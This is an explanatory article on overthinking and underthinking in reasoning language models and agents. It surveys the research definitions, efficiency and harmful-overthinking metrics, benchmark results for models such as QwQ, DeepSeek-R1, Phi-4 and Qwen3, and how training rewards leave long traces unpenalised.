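# Overthinking and underthinking in reasoning models and agents

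## What reasoning models and agents do when they think

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. Overthinking and underthinking are the usual names for failures in that chain of thought, such as writing a thousand words on a trivial sum, losing a right answer already reached, or leaving a good approach after a few lines. Some reasoning models also work as agents, running in a loop in which they take actions, such as running code, and receive the results. In that setting, the model may reason instead of acting. Researchers have studied these failures since late 2024, mostly on mathematics problems and software repairs, and do not all define the two terms the same way.

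### From tokens to a reasoning trace

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence for OpenAI's coding agent: software turns the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. At each step the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z(v), and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

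P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), summing over all tokens w

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The lower the temperature, T, the more often the software draws the top-scoring token.

This random draw, or sampling, is why two runs on the same question differ. Suppose a model has just written that the answer is 3. The two most likely next words are "So", which leads to the final answer, and "Wait", which leads to another check. If "Wait" scores one point lower, it comes up 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 16% of the time at 0.6. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.6 for most of its experiments. At that setting, ten such choices in a row would produce at least one extra check in about 82% of runs. These scores are invented, but in any run a single draw can change the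 rest of the text, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

Chain of thought began as a way of prompting. Users found that when they asked a model to think step by step, it wrote out intermediate steps and gave better answers. Reasoning models write these steps without being asked, and the text of one attempt at one question is called a reasoning trace. Marjanović and colleagues print a short trace from DeepSeek-R1, which was given a problem about the total number of bolts in a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model restates the problem, works out that the robe needs one bolt of white, and gets a total of 3. It then reconsiders what "half that much" refers to three times, getting 3 each time, before it gives its final answer.

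In this literature, "thinking" mostly means producing a text trace. The trace is not a transcript of the computation inside the model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reports that models often leave out of their traces cues that demonstrably influenced the answer.

### How long reasoning became standard

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American high school mathematics exam, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI had trained o1's chain of thought by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to make them more likely. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computing that the model uses while it answers. Each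 token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain of thought uses more test-time compute. Repeated attempts also use more, and taking the most common answer out of 64 raised o1's score to 83%.

OpenAI hid o1's traces and showed users a summary. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead made R1's traces and weights (the numbers that make up the network) open to anyone when it released the model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how a preliminary version, R1-Zero, was trained. The model was rewarded equally for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the prescribed markers, but not for what the reasoning said. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more common, and accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

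The reward for R1-Zero did not penalise length, up to a cap of 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek later doubled. So it did not favour a trace that stopped at the first correct answer over one that continued for another five thousand tokens and gave the same answer. That makes overlong traces unsurprising, though it does not prove what causes them.

Hu and colleagues credit R1 with establishing the now dominant training recipe, in which developers first fine-tune a model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. Much of the early research on overthinking uses R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, because outsiders could read their reasoning traces. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

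Developers now let users request an amount of thinking, called a reasoning budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older kind, in which the user sets a number of thinking tokens for each request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, which covers the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, describes five effort levels, from "low" to "max", that replace the number. The levels are soft guidance, because the model decides for each request whether to think at all and may not think even at the highest level. A requested budget is therefore not the same as the length of the resulting trace, and an experiment that varies one has not necessarily controlled the other.

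### The agent loop

An agent is a model plus a program that carries out the actions the model requests. In Bolin's account, the agent runs in a loop, and each pass starts with a prompt containing the user's instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model produces either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The full record of actions, results and any visible reasoning is called the trajectory.

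For example, a user reports that a function for averaging a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. The agent opens the file. In its reasoning, the model works out that the code divides by the length of the list, which is zero, and that returning 0 would prevent the crash. It edits the line and runs the project's tests. The crash is gone, but one test still fails because another part of the program relies on the function returning no value for an empty list, rather than 0. The model reads this result, changes the line again, reruns the tests and reports that they pass.

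Reasoning was enough to find the division by zero. Studying the function more closely could not have revealed the other requirement, which was elsewhere in the program and came to light only through the test. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, describe good practice as forming a hypothesis about a failing test and still running the test in good time to see how it actually fails.

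### The tests

Five sets of problems supply most of the evidence.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. The robe question is one of them.
- MATH500 draws on high-school mathematics competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each paper has 15 problems, and researchers usually treat each year's 30 as one test.
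- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Its best-quality subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198.
- SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the project's unit tests decide whether the repair works.

In 2024, OpenAI already considered GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 is drawn from, too easy to tell the best models apart. This is an advantage for studying overthinking, because the unnecessary part of a model's trace is easier to identify when the model almost always gets the answer right.

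### Three meanings of overthinking

The oldest of the three meanings of overthinking is waste. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for excessive computing on simple problems with minimal benefit. In its main example, QwQ-32B-Preview answers "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" with 13 separate solutions, all of which reach 5. This is redundant overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after a correct answer and leaves it unchanged. It uses up the user's time and money but doesn't make the answer worse. The last three rounds of the robe trace are a milder case.

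In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) focus more on answers that get worse. They cut a trace after each step and make the model answer from what it has written so far. Any reasoning past the first cut that yields a correct answer counts as overthinking. This overthinking is harmful if the final answer is wrong and redundant, or "verbose" in their terms, if the final answer is still correct.

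The first correct forced answer can be right by luck, particularly on a multiple-choice question. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) instead generates several answers at each cut and looks for the shortest part of the trace at which the share of correct ones is highest. For example, a model might answer correctly three times in ten after step 5 and nine times in ten after step 20. If its single forced answer at step 5 happens to be right, the first-correct rule counts the next fifteen steps as overthinking, while the stricter rule counts them as useful.

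Cuadron and colleagues use a different definition, in which an agent overthinks when it relies too much on internal reasoning and fails to seek or use feedback from its environment. An agent that tried to fix the averaging function by returning 0 and declared the job done without running the tests would be overthinking by this definition, even if its trace were only a few lines long. They name three patterns: planning without acting, issuing a chain of dependent actions without waiting for results, and ending a task based on a predicted result. They argue that a larger reasoning budget would not fix this, because the model's picture of its environment is incomplete and the resulting errors compound.

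Hu and colleagues apply the term "overthinking" to nearly all of this behavior, including switching between ideas without developing any, which other researchers call underthinking. Rates of overthinking from different papers are therefore not comparable without checking what each paper counted.

### Two meanings of underthinking

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for when a model leaves a promising line of thought before working it out, regardless of the response's total length. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens on one problem and moved through 25 lines of thought. The first, complete after 411 tokens, could have led to the solution, but the model spent the remaining 7,270 or so tokens on others and finished with a guess. *SteadyThought* (2026) still uses the term this way, but notes that some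 switching is necessary because a model has to be able to leave a failing approach.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, use "underthinking" to mean thinking too little on a hard problem. They compared a small model that wrote out its reasoning with a far larger one that did not, and kept only the types of task on which the small model led by more than ten percentage points. On the resulting test, the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 29.2% and the large one, Qwen3-235B, scored 18.9%. The scores show that on some tasks, having more than a hundred times as many parameters does not make up for the lack of written reasoning. They do not show how often reasoning matters in general, because the tasks were selected for such a gap.

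These two faults need different remedies. A model that thinks too little needs a larger token budget, but one that keeps switching between lines of reasoning may already have used an enormous budget, and more tokens could just lead to more switching. From here on, "underthinking" means leaving a promising line of reasoning too soon, and the other fault is called "too little thinking".

A single response can show both overthinking and underthinking in these senses, so the two are not opposites. Marjanović and colleagues give a trace in which R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, must sit together. The model treats the three as one block. That leaves six units, which can be arranged around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can change places within the block in 3! = 6 ways, for a correct total of 720. The model then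 tries another method, fixing Pierre's seat and putting Rosa and Thomas on either side, and gets 240, which contradicts the first result. By the thirteenth cycle of reconsideration it is at 240 again. In the eighteenth it starts on a new formula and drops it within a line, and in the twentieth it gets 480.

The second method also works. Pierre can sit in the middle of the group or at either end, and each case gives 240 seatings, so the total is again 720. The model counted only one of the three cases. Its trace was too long, since the right answer appeared near the beginning, but it was also shallow, because a few more lines on the second method would have resolved the contradiction that kept the model going.

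Differences in measurement can also make the two faults harder to tell apart. Caldarella and colleagues make the model answer from an early part of its trace, whereas Wang and colleagues have other models judge whether an abandoned thought could lead to the right answer. A wrong response that began well might therefore count as harmful overthinking in the first study and as underthinking in the second.

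### Behavioural consistency

Behavioural consistency is the degree to which a model produces the same outcome when it repeats a task. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that consistency is independent of correctness. Suppose two models each attempt the robe question ten times and never get it right. One answers 4 every time because it always takes "half that much" to mean half of the total. The other answers 4, then 2, then 5, then 1, and continues with no pattern. Both models score zero, but only the first is consistent.

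The difference matters for anyone who has to repair or rely on the model. In the first case, the model has one identifiable misreading, and asking it again is useless. In the second, asking again may well produce a different answer, and voting over many attempts helps on any question where the right answer is the most common one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake.

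Inconsistency can be a fault even when each outcome looks reasonable on its own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and refuses it twice. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) looks at the agent's steps, checking whether it picks the same tools, in the same order and with the same inputs, on every run. Consistency of steps needs to be measured separately from consistency of outcomes, because two agents may repair the averaging function equally reliably even if one always follows the same steps and the other changes them each time.

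## Long reasoning on easy problems

Chen and colleagues, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released the first systematic study of overthinking in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released an early version of o1. The study, later published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, asked whether reasoning models use their extra test-time compute sensibly. When asked to add 2 and 3, these models used about twenty times as many tokens on average as conventional models (1,953% more) and got the same answer.

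### Thirteen ways to add 2 and 3

QwQ-32B-Preview's 13 solutions totaled 901 tokens. The first stated the answer in 39 tokens. The second broke the addition into smaller steps, the third counted objects, and the fourth and fifth reused those two methods. Later the model checked the result by subtraction, solved a simple equation, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic or a programming language could change the sum. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens on the same question, with examples involving apples, fingers and a number line.

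A "solution" here means any part of the response that states an answer. Chen and colleagues had one conventional model, Llama-3.3-70B, split each response into solutions, and another, GPT-4o, group the solutions by reasoning strategy. They then defined two measures. The first is outcome efficiency, the share of tokens that the model needed to reach its first correct answer:

Outcome efficiency = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

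N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to question i, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For the sum above, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

The second measure, process efficiency, answers a possible defence of long responses, which is that a second approach to a problem can be valuable even when the first one worked. It counts the tokens in solutions that bring in a new strategy, whether or not they are correct:

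Process efficiency = (1/N) Σ Dᵢ / Tᵢ

Dᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions that are the first to use their strategy. GPT-4o sorted QwQ's 13 solutions into seven groups by strategy. The first solutions in these groups are 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12. They have a total of 323 tokens, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

Both numbers are imperfect measures of waste. Outcome efficiency depends on an answer key, which the model doesn't have. A model that solves a problem and then checks it once at the same length scores 50%, even though one check is often useful. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer responses that stop at the first correct solution, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When the preferred responses included one further solution, accuracy was 92.8%. Process efficiency rewards novelty, so it counts the detour through other number systems as efficient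 but would not count carefully redoing a long multiplication.

Wrong answers also lower outcome efficiency. A conventional model that writes a single solution has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 23.3% of the AIME problems, so its outcome efficiency on them is 23.3%, even though it wrote nothing superfluous.

### Do easier problems draw more solutions?

Chen and colleagues ran both models on three sets of problems. The easiest was ASDIV, a collection of 2,305 elementary school word problems, followed by GSM8K and MATH500.

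| Problems | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
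| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

On ASDIV, Llama-3.3-70B got 95.6% right with 166 tokens per response. The two reasoning models used four to five times as many tokens and scored about 1.5 percentage points higher. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a check, and the third was more likely to use a new strategy. New strategies became rarer again from the fourth solution on.

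The paper also argues that models write more solutions for easier problems, but the evidence is modest. QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions per problem on ASDIV, 3.1 on GSM8K and 3.2 on the much harder MATH500, so the number doesn't fall steadily as problems get harder. R1 averaged 4.5 on ASDIV and 4.3 on MATH500. The gap is wider within MATH500, where QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, and R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9.

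Total length, by contrast, rose with difficulty, because each solution to a hard problem is longer. Dividing QwQ's tokens by its solutions gives about 210 tokens per solution on ASDIV and 750 on MATH500. Very roughly, QwQ wrote 400 surplus tokens per correct response on ASDIV and 1,000 on MATH500. A larger share of the reasoning on easy problems is therefore surplus, but hard problems have more surplus tokens per response. A developer who wants to cut total costs might save more on the hard problems.

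Newer measurements give similar shares. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models, on five benchmarks, wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on their final answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the strongest of the five, used over half its tokens for checking, rephrasing and rederiving. The count starts when the model settles on its final answer, right or wrong, rather than at the first correct answer. It therefore needs no answer key, but the result is only loosely comparable with outcome efficiency.

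### Basic arithmetic

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tests 53 models on 14 kinds of task that have one computable answer, such as adding, sorting or finding the median of a list. These tasks avoid most of the ambiguity of word problems. A program generated fresh problems with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, so models could not have memorised the answers.

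Its most useful comparison is between two Microsoft models of the same size, Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4 answered 78.9% of the problems correctly with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning answered 72.2% correctly with 6,066 tokens, 16 times as many. Phi-4 used 47 tokens to divide 846 by 18 and give the answer, 47. Phi-4-reasoning's working was valid but took 1,456 tokens. It found the answer by long division, then multiplied 47 by 18, factorised both numbers and estimated the quotient from 900/20.

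Srivastava and colleagues define a model as overthinking on a task if another model writes less and is at least as accurate. They also combine accuracy (A) and token efficiency (E) into an Overthinking Score, 2AE/(A+E), where higher is better. E runs from 0 for the highest average token count in the evaluation to 1 for the lowest. Phi-4 scores 0.863 and Phi-4-reasoning scores 0.352.

Reasoning does not always make arithmetic worse. The reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini used about 11 times as many tokens but raised accuracy from 55% to 70%. Adding 64 numbers is simple for a calculator, but a small language model can easily make mistakes if it doesn't write down the intermediate sums.

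OpenAI's models also needed a little reasoning to do well on these tasks, but gained almost nothing from more. GPT-5 scored 84% at minimal effort, 96% at low, and 97% at medium and high. The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, rose from 52% at minimal effort to 93% at low. The older o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort.

The number of tokens used for that further thinking is harder to establish. The comparison of effort levels lists about 20 tokens per response for GPT-5, while another comparison in the same paper lists 992 at nearly the same accuracy. The lower figure probably excludes the hidden reasoning. If 992 is the full count, GPT-5 used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the conventional GPT-4.1, which averaged 409 and scored 92%. That gap is much smaller than the twentyfold gap on "2 plus 3", but the tasks are different and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

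Srivastava and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens to see whether reasoning models could adapt. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell from 86.5% to 35.2%, and the share of its responses that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 99% to 50%. The researchers interpret such drops in score as a sign that the models rely on long exploration whatever the problem. But many responses probably hit the cap before they reached an answer, so the test shows that the model didn't shorten its reasoning to fit, not that it needed all of it.

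### What the extra steps consist of

Token counts don't show what a model does with its extra tokens, so Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, built a tool called TRACE. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a reasoning trace into sub-thoughts, each of which must make sense on its own, complete a step of reasoning and state an answer. Gemini also labels whether each sub-thought verifies or corrects the one just before it, backtracks to an older one, branches out to a new method, or follows a sidetrack.

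One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about a Doctor Jones, who has nine hours at a clinic, nine inpatients who take 20 minutes each and ten appointments of 30 minutes. How many hours are left for updating records? Qwen3-235B-A22B's trace has four sub-thoughts:

1. The model adds 180 and 300 minutes, converts the total to eight hours and concludes that one hour is left.
2. It repeats the same calculation as a check.
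3. It wonders whether the nine hours include breaks, notes that the problem mentions none, and keeps its answer.
4. It checks once more that 480 minutes are eight hours and gives the final answer, 1.

TRACE then turns the trace into a graph, with a point for each different answer and an arrow for each move between sub-thoughts. Doctor Jones's graph is a single point with loops, because the answer never changes. Zhang and colleagues combined the graphs of similar questions and found two main patterns in traces with three or more different answers. In the Late Landing pattern, early answers are mostly wrong, and the model eventually reaches the right one and verifies it repeatedly. Most of the open models they examined behaved like this. In the Explorer pattern, which they found in Qwen3-235B-A22B, the correct answer can appear at any stage, and the model then tries alternatives and sometimes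 abandons the correct answer.

These patterns come from questions on which the model changes its answer, so they describe moderately hard problems better than trivial ones. On the easiest questions, the model often gives only one answer, and the extra reasoning is mainly repeated checks. The labels also depend on the judgement of one model, Gemini, which had access to the correct answer when it assigned them.

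The graphs led Zhang and colleagues to define overthinking as starting when one more sub-thought improves accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. They applied this definition to questions that ask for the date a given number of days after another date. When they made Qwen3-32B answer after eight sub-thoughts, it was right 84.8% of the time, and a ninth raised this to 85.1%. They set the threshold at one percentage point, so everything after the eighth sub-thought counts as overthinking. With a threshold of 0.1 points, the ninth would not have counted as overthinking. The definition at least makes researchers state how much accuracy an extra sub-thought must add to be worthwhile.

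Srivastava and colleagues labelled about 5,000 arithmetic responses by hand and found more varied patterns. Redundant verification was the main pattern in 41% of Phi-4-reasoning's long traces, irrelevant exploration in 22% and self-contradiction in 18%. Only 16% mainly broke the problem into helpful steps, compared with 89% of the long traces from the ordinary Phi-4. For GPT-5, self-contradiction was the most common kind of waste, at 31%, and 38% of traces were mainly helpful. The GPT-5 figures deserve less weight because OpenAI doesn't show the model's full reasoning, and it is unclear what text the annotators read.

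In rare cases the model failed to stop. Qwen3-4B correctly worked out that 5 was the most frequent number in a list of six, then wrote the letter "n" more than 900 times.

The survey by Hu and colleagues cites further research in which reflection at answer time mostly confirmed the existing answer. It also reports that when a question lacks necessary information, models often notice the gap early but still speculate at length about what the user might have meant.

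### Beyond mathematics

In mathematics, writing down steps has an obvious purpose. Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks that need little reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking switched on or off, which allows a comparison within the same model. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, thinking off | Words, thinking on |
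|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 94.9% | 100% | 42 | 290 |
| Simple date arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 63 | 1,004 |
| Easy logic puzzles | 87.5% | 99.6% | 376 | 686 |
| Questions about a short passage | 74.8% | 70.2% | 21 | 222 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 98.3% | 98.0% | 15 | 255 |
| Factual questions from memory | 8.8% | 7.3% | 48 | 976 |

The clearest waste is in the last row. With thinking on, the model wrote about 20 times as much and got 29 of 400 questions right instead of 35, a difference small enough to be chance. Thinking plausibly didn't help because a model can't derive an obscure fact it never stored, the way it can work out an unknown sum in steps. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B improved slightly with thinking on this task, from 12.8% to 15%, but wrote 1,090 words instead of 39.

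Whether a problem is easy also depends on the model. Thinking raised the small Qwen3-0.6B's score from 5% to 35% on the simple date questions and from 27% to 75% on the logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for the simple reasoning tasks, the benefit mostly disappears at around 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A small change to a question can also make thinking worthwhile. The simplest date questions ask, for example, what month comes 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. A harder version asks for the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, so the model has to account for leap years and months of different lengths. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the harder version from 18% to 83%, though its output also grew from 377 words to about 4,000.

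Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow range between tasks too easy to need it and tasks beyond the model's capacity. They base the upper limit on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which reached only about 50% on the harder date questions even with thinking on. Their full results cast doubt on this limit, because the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 85–90% on the same questions and wrote more. The largest model may have struggled because of how it reasons rather than because it lacks capacity. The evidence that thinking is wasted on easy tasks is much better.

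### Why training leaves surplus length unpunished

Models learn to write these extra tokens, even though they achieve little, partly because rewards like R1-Zero's don't penalize length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's first answer to an easy problem is right 97% of the time, and that a further check takes 300 tokens, fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 0.1% of the time. The check raises expected accuracy by 0.03 × 0.2 − 0.97 × 0.001, or about half a percentage point. Without a length penalty, any check that raises expected accuracy also raises expected reward, however small the gain or long the check. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a penalty of 0.00002 points per token would subtract 0.006 points for the 300 tokens, slightly more than the check's expected gain of about 0.005.

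A common training algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, makes the indifference to length on easy problems especially plain. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

Advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to an easy question are correct and only correctness is rewarded, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so training on that question doesn't favor a 40-token answer over a 900-token one. The model's habits on easy questions would then come mostly from harder ones, where rechecking sometimes corrects a wrong answer. This follows from the formula, but it doesn't prove that habits carried over from harder questions explain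 the long traces researchers observe.

There is good evidence that correct answers to the same problem can differ greatly in length. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ for each of a large set of mathematics problems. Among the correct responses to each problem, the shortest averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259.

The evidence that the reward itself causes the extra reasoning is weaker. *CODA* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to one trained with a method that adjusts the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. In one test question, Danny finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at the park, and the model has to work out how many more wrappers than caps Danny found. The question also gives the numbers now in the collection, which are irrelevant. On problems like this, the GRPO model often restated the question or elaborated on irrelevant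 details, while the other model usually started calculating right away. This difference is what we would expect if the reward caused the extra reasoning, but the comparison relies on selected examples.

Models can also pick up long reasoning by imitation. Srivastava and colleagues attribute it to training on written-out chains of thought, mainly based on comparisons between pairs such as Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning. Their comparison of Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen3-14B, which used 14 times as many tokens, is weaker evidence because the two models belong to different generations and differ in more than their reasoning training.

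Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning can still reason briefly on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues tested several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Those with 7 billion parameters or more wrote about 60 words of reasoning on first-grade problems and got 93–96% of them right. The Qwen3 models wrote about 150 to 270 words and got 97–100%. The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as whether a model is trained on reasoning at all.

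Developers also have a reason to keep some apparently useless reflection in those examples. Research cited in a survey by Hu and colleagues found that training on traces with reflection makes a model's first attempt more accurate, even though the reflection seldom changes the answer. The survey also reports that a model's internal activity often contains information about whether its answer is correct, but that the model doesn't reliably use this information to stop. Rewarding only the final answer does little to teach the model to do so on problems it already gets right.

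## Reasoning past a correct answer

Extra reasoning usually doesn't change the answer. But sometimes a model reaches the right answer partway through its trace, keeps reasoning, and ends with a wrong one. In an example from Caldarella and colleagues, a model has to work out which population in a food web would shrink if the gulls disappeared. At one point it answers krill, which is correct, but its final answer is herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

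In harmful overthinking, a model reaches a correct answer but keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell that this happened. These cases are hard to count because most traces state an answer only at the end, so Caldarella and colleagues made models answer early.

### Forcing an answer at every step

The researchers split a full trace at its line breaks and treat each piece as one step. They cut the trace after every step and also before the first, so one version contains no reasoning. They end each shortened trace with a fixed sentence to the effect that the answer has suddenly become clear, followed by the opening of an answer box, which the model fills in. A second, smaller model extracts the answer from the text, and the researchers compare it with the answer key.

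In this invented five-step trace, the question is how much 12 pens cost if a shop sells them at three for €2.

| Cut after step | What the step adds | Forced answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | €24 | No |
| 1 | The shop sells the pens in threes | €6 | No |
| 2 | 12 pens make four groups of three | €8 | Yes |
| 3 | Four groups at €2 each cost €8 | €8 | Yes |
| 4 | The offer might mean three pens for the price of two | €8 | Yes |
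| 5 | Then 12 pens cost as much as eight, which is €16 at €2 each | €16 | No |

The first correct answer comes after step 2, so steps 3 to 5 are overthinking, and the wrong final answer makes it harmful.

The harmful overthinking rate, H, is the share of all questions on which this happens:

H = (1/|D|) Σ h(x), summing over all questions x in D

D is the set of questions, and |D| is the number of questions. h(x) is 1 if at least one cut gives the right answer and the full trace gives a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. For the pens question, h(x) is 1. Suppose the test has three more questions. The model gets the second right at every cut, the third wrong at every cut, and the fourth wrong at first but right from step 3 to the end. h(x) is 0 for all three, so H is 1/4, or 25%.

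H always equals the accuracy the model would have if someone with the answer key stopped every trace at its first correct cut, minus its ordinary accuracy. On these four questions, the model's ordinary accuracy is 50%. Stopping the traces this way would raise it to 75%, because the model would also get the pens question right.

### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues used six sets of questions to test five open models that reason about images and text. AI2D asks about scientific diagrams, MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse contain mathematics problems with pictures, and MMStar and VMCBench ask more general questions about images. The table gives the harmful overthinking rate on four of the six sets.

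| Model | AI2D | VMCBench | MathVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Models more often reached a right answer and then abandoned it on the two hardest test sets. On MathVerse, DualMind-VLM did this on 11.2% of questions and R1-VL on 15.7%. On MathVision, R1-VL's accuracy would have risen by 23.3 percentage points if its reasoning had been stopped at the first point where it would have answered correctly. Averaged over all models and tests, the gain would be about ten points, more than the models gained from their reasoning training.

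The lost answers help explain why reasoning sometimes seems to have no effect. On VMCBench, ThinkLite-VL got 75.7% of questions right with no reasoning and 75.1% right with a full trace. It was right at some cut on 84.3% of the questions, so reasoning added right answers on 8.6% of them, but by the end of the trace the model had lost right answers on 9.2%. On MathVerse, R1-VL gained far more right answers than it lost. Its accuracy rose from 26.2% without reasoning to 52.8% with a full trace, with right answers gained on 42.3% of questions and lost on 15.7%.

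Language models without images show the same pattern, with higher rates. The "lost" column is again H.

| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full trace | First correct cut | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

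Full reasoning still did much better than none on both tests, so these figures don't justify switching it off. The AIME percentages are also based on only 30 problems. Oddly, Qwen3 solved a quarter of them without any reasoning. Guessing would almost never succeed, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

Caldarella and colleagues also followed the image models' traces past the first cut at which the forced answer was correct. The chance that the forced answer was still correct fell quickly and levelled off at around 20% after about 100 further steps. The average trace had only 17 steps, so the 20% figure describes only a few long traces, which probably come from questions that were hard for the model anyway.

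### The mistakes that replace a right answer

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the last correct cut with the end of the trace in 4,842 harmful traces from the image models. In the pens example, that would isolate step 5. They then used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to classify the new mistake into one of three categories based on both versions.

- A visual error misreads or invents something in the picture. One model correctly counted six bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.
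- A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra. One model had an angle right at 65°, then wrote that 2x = 23° and concluded that x = 61°.
- A logical error covers other unjustified changes, such as the switch from krill to herring.

Calculation errors were never the largest category for any model on any test. Their share ranged from zero to 20.6% and was often below 10%. Logical errors made up more than half of the cases on MathVerse for four of the five models, including 70.9% for R1-VL. Visual errors were more common on tests where the picture mattered most, accounting for 73.8% of ThinkLite-VL's cases on MathVision and 64.5% on AI2D.

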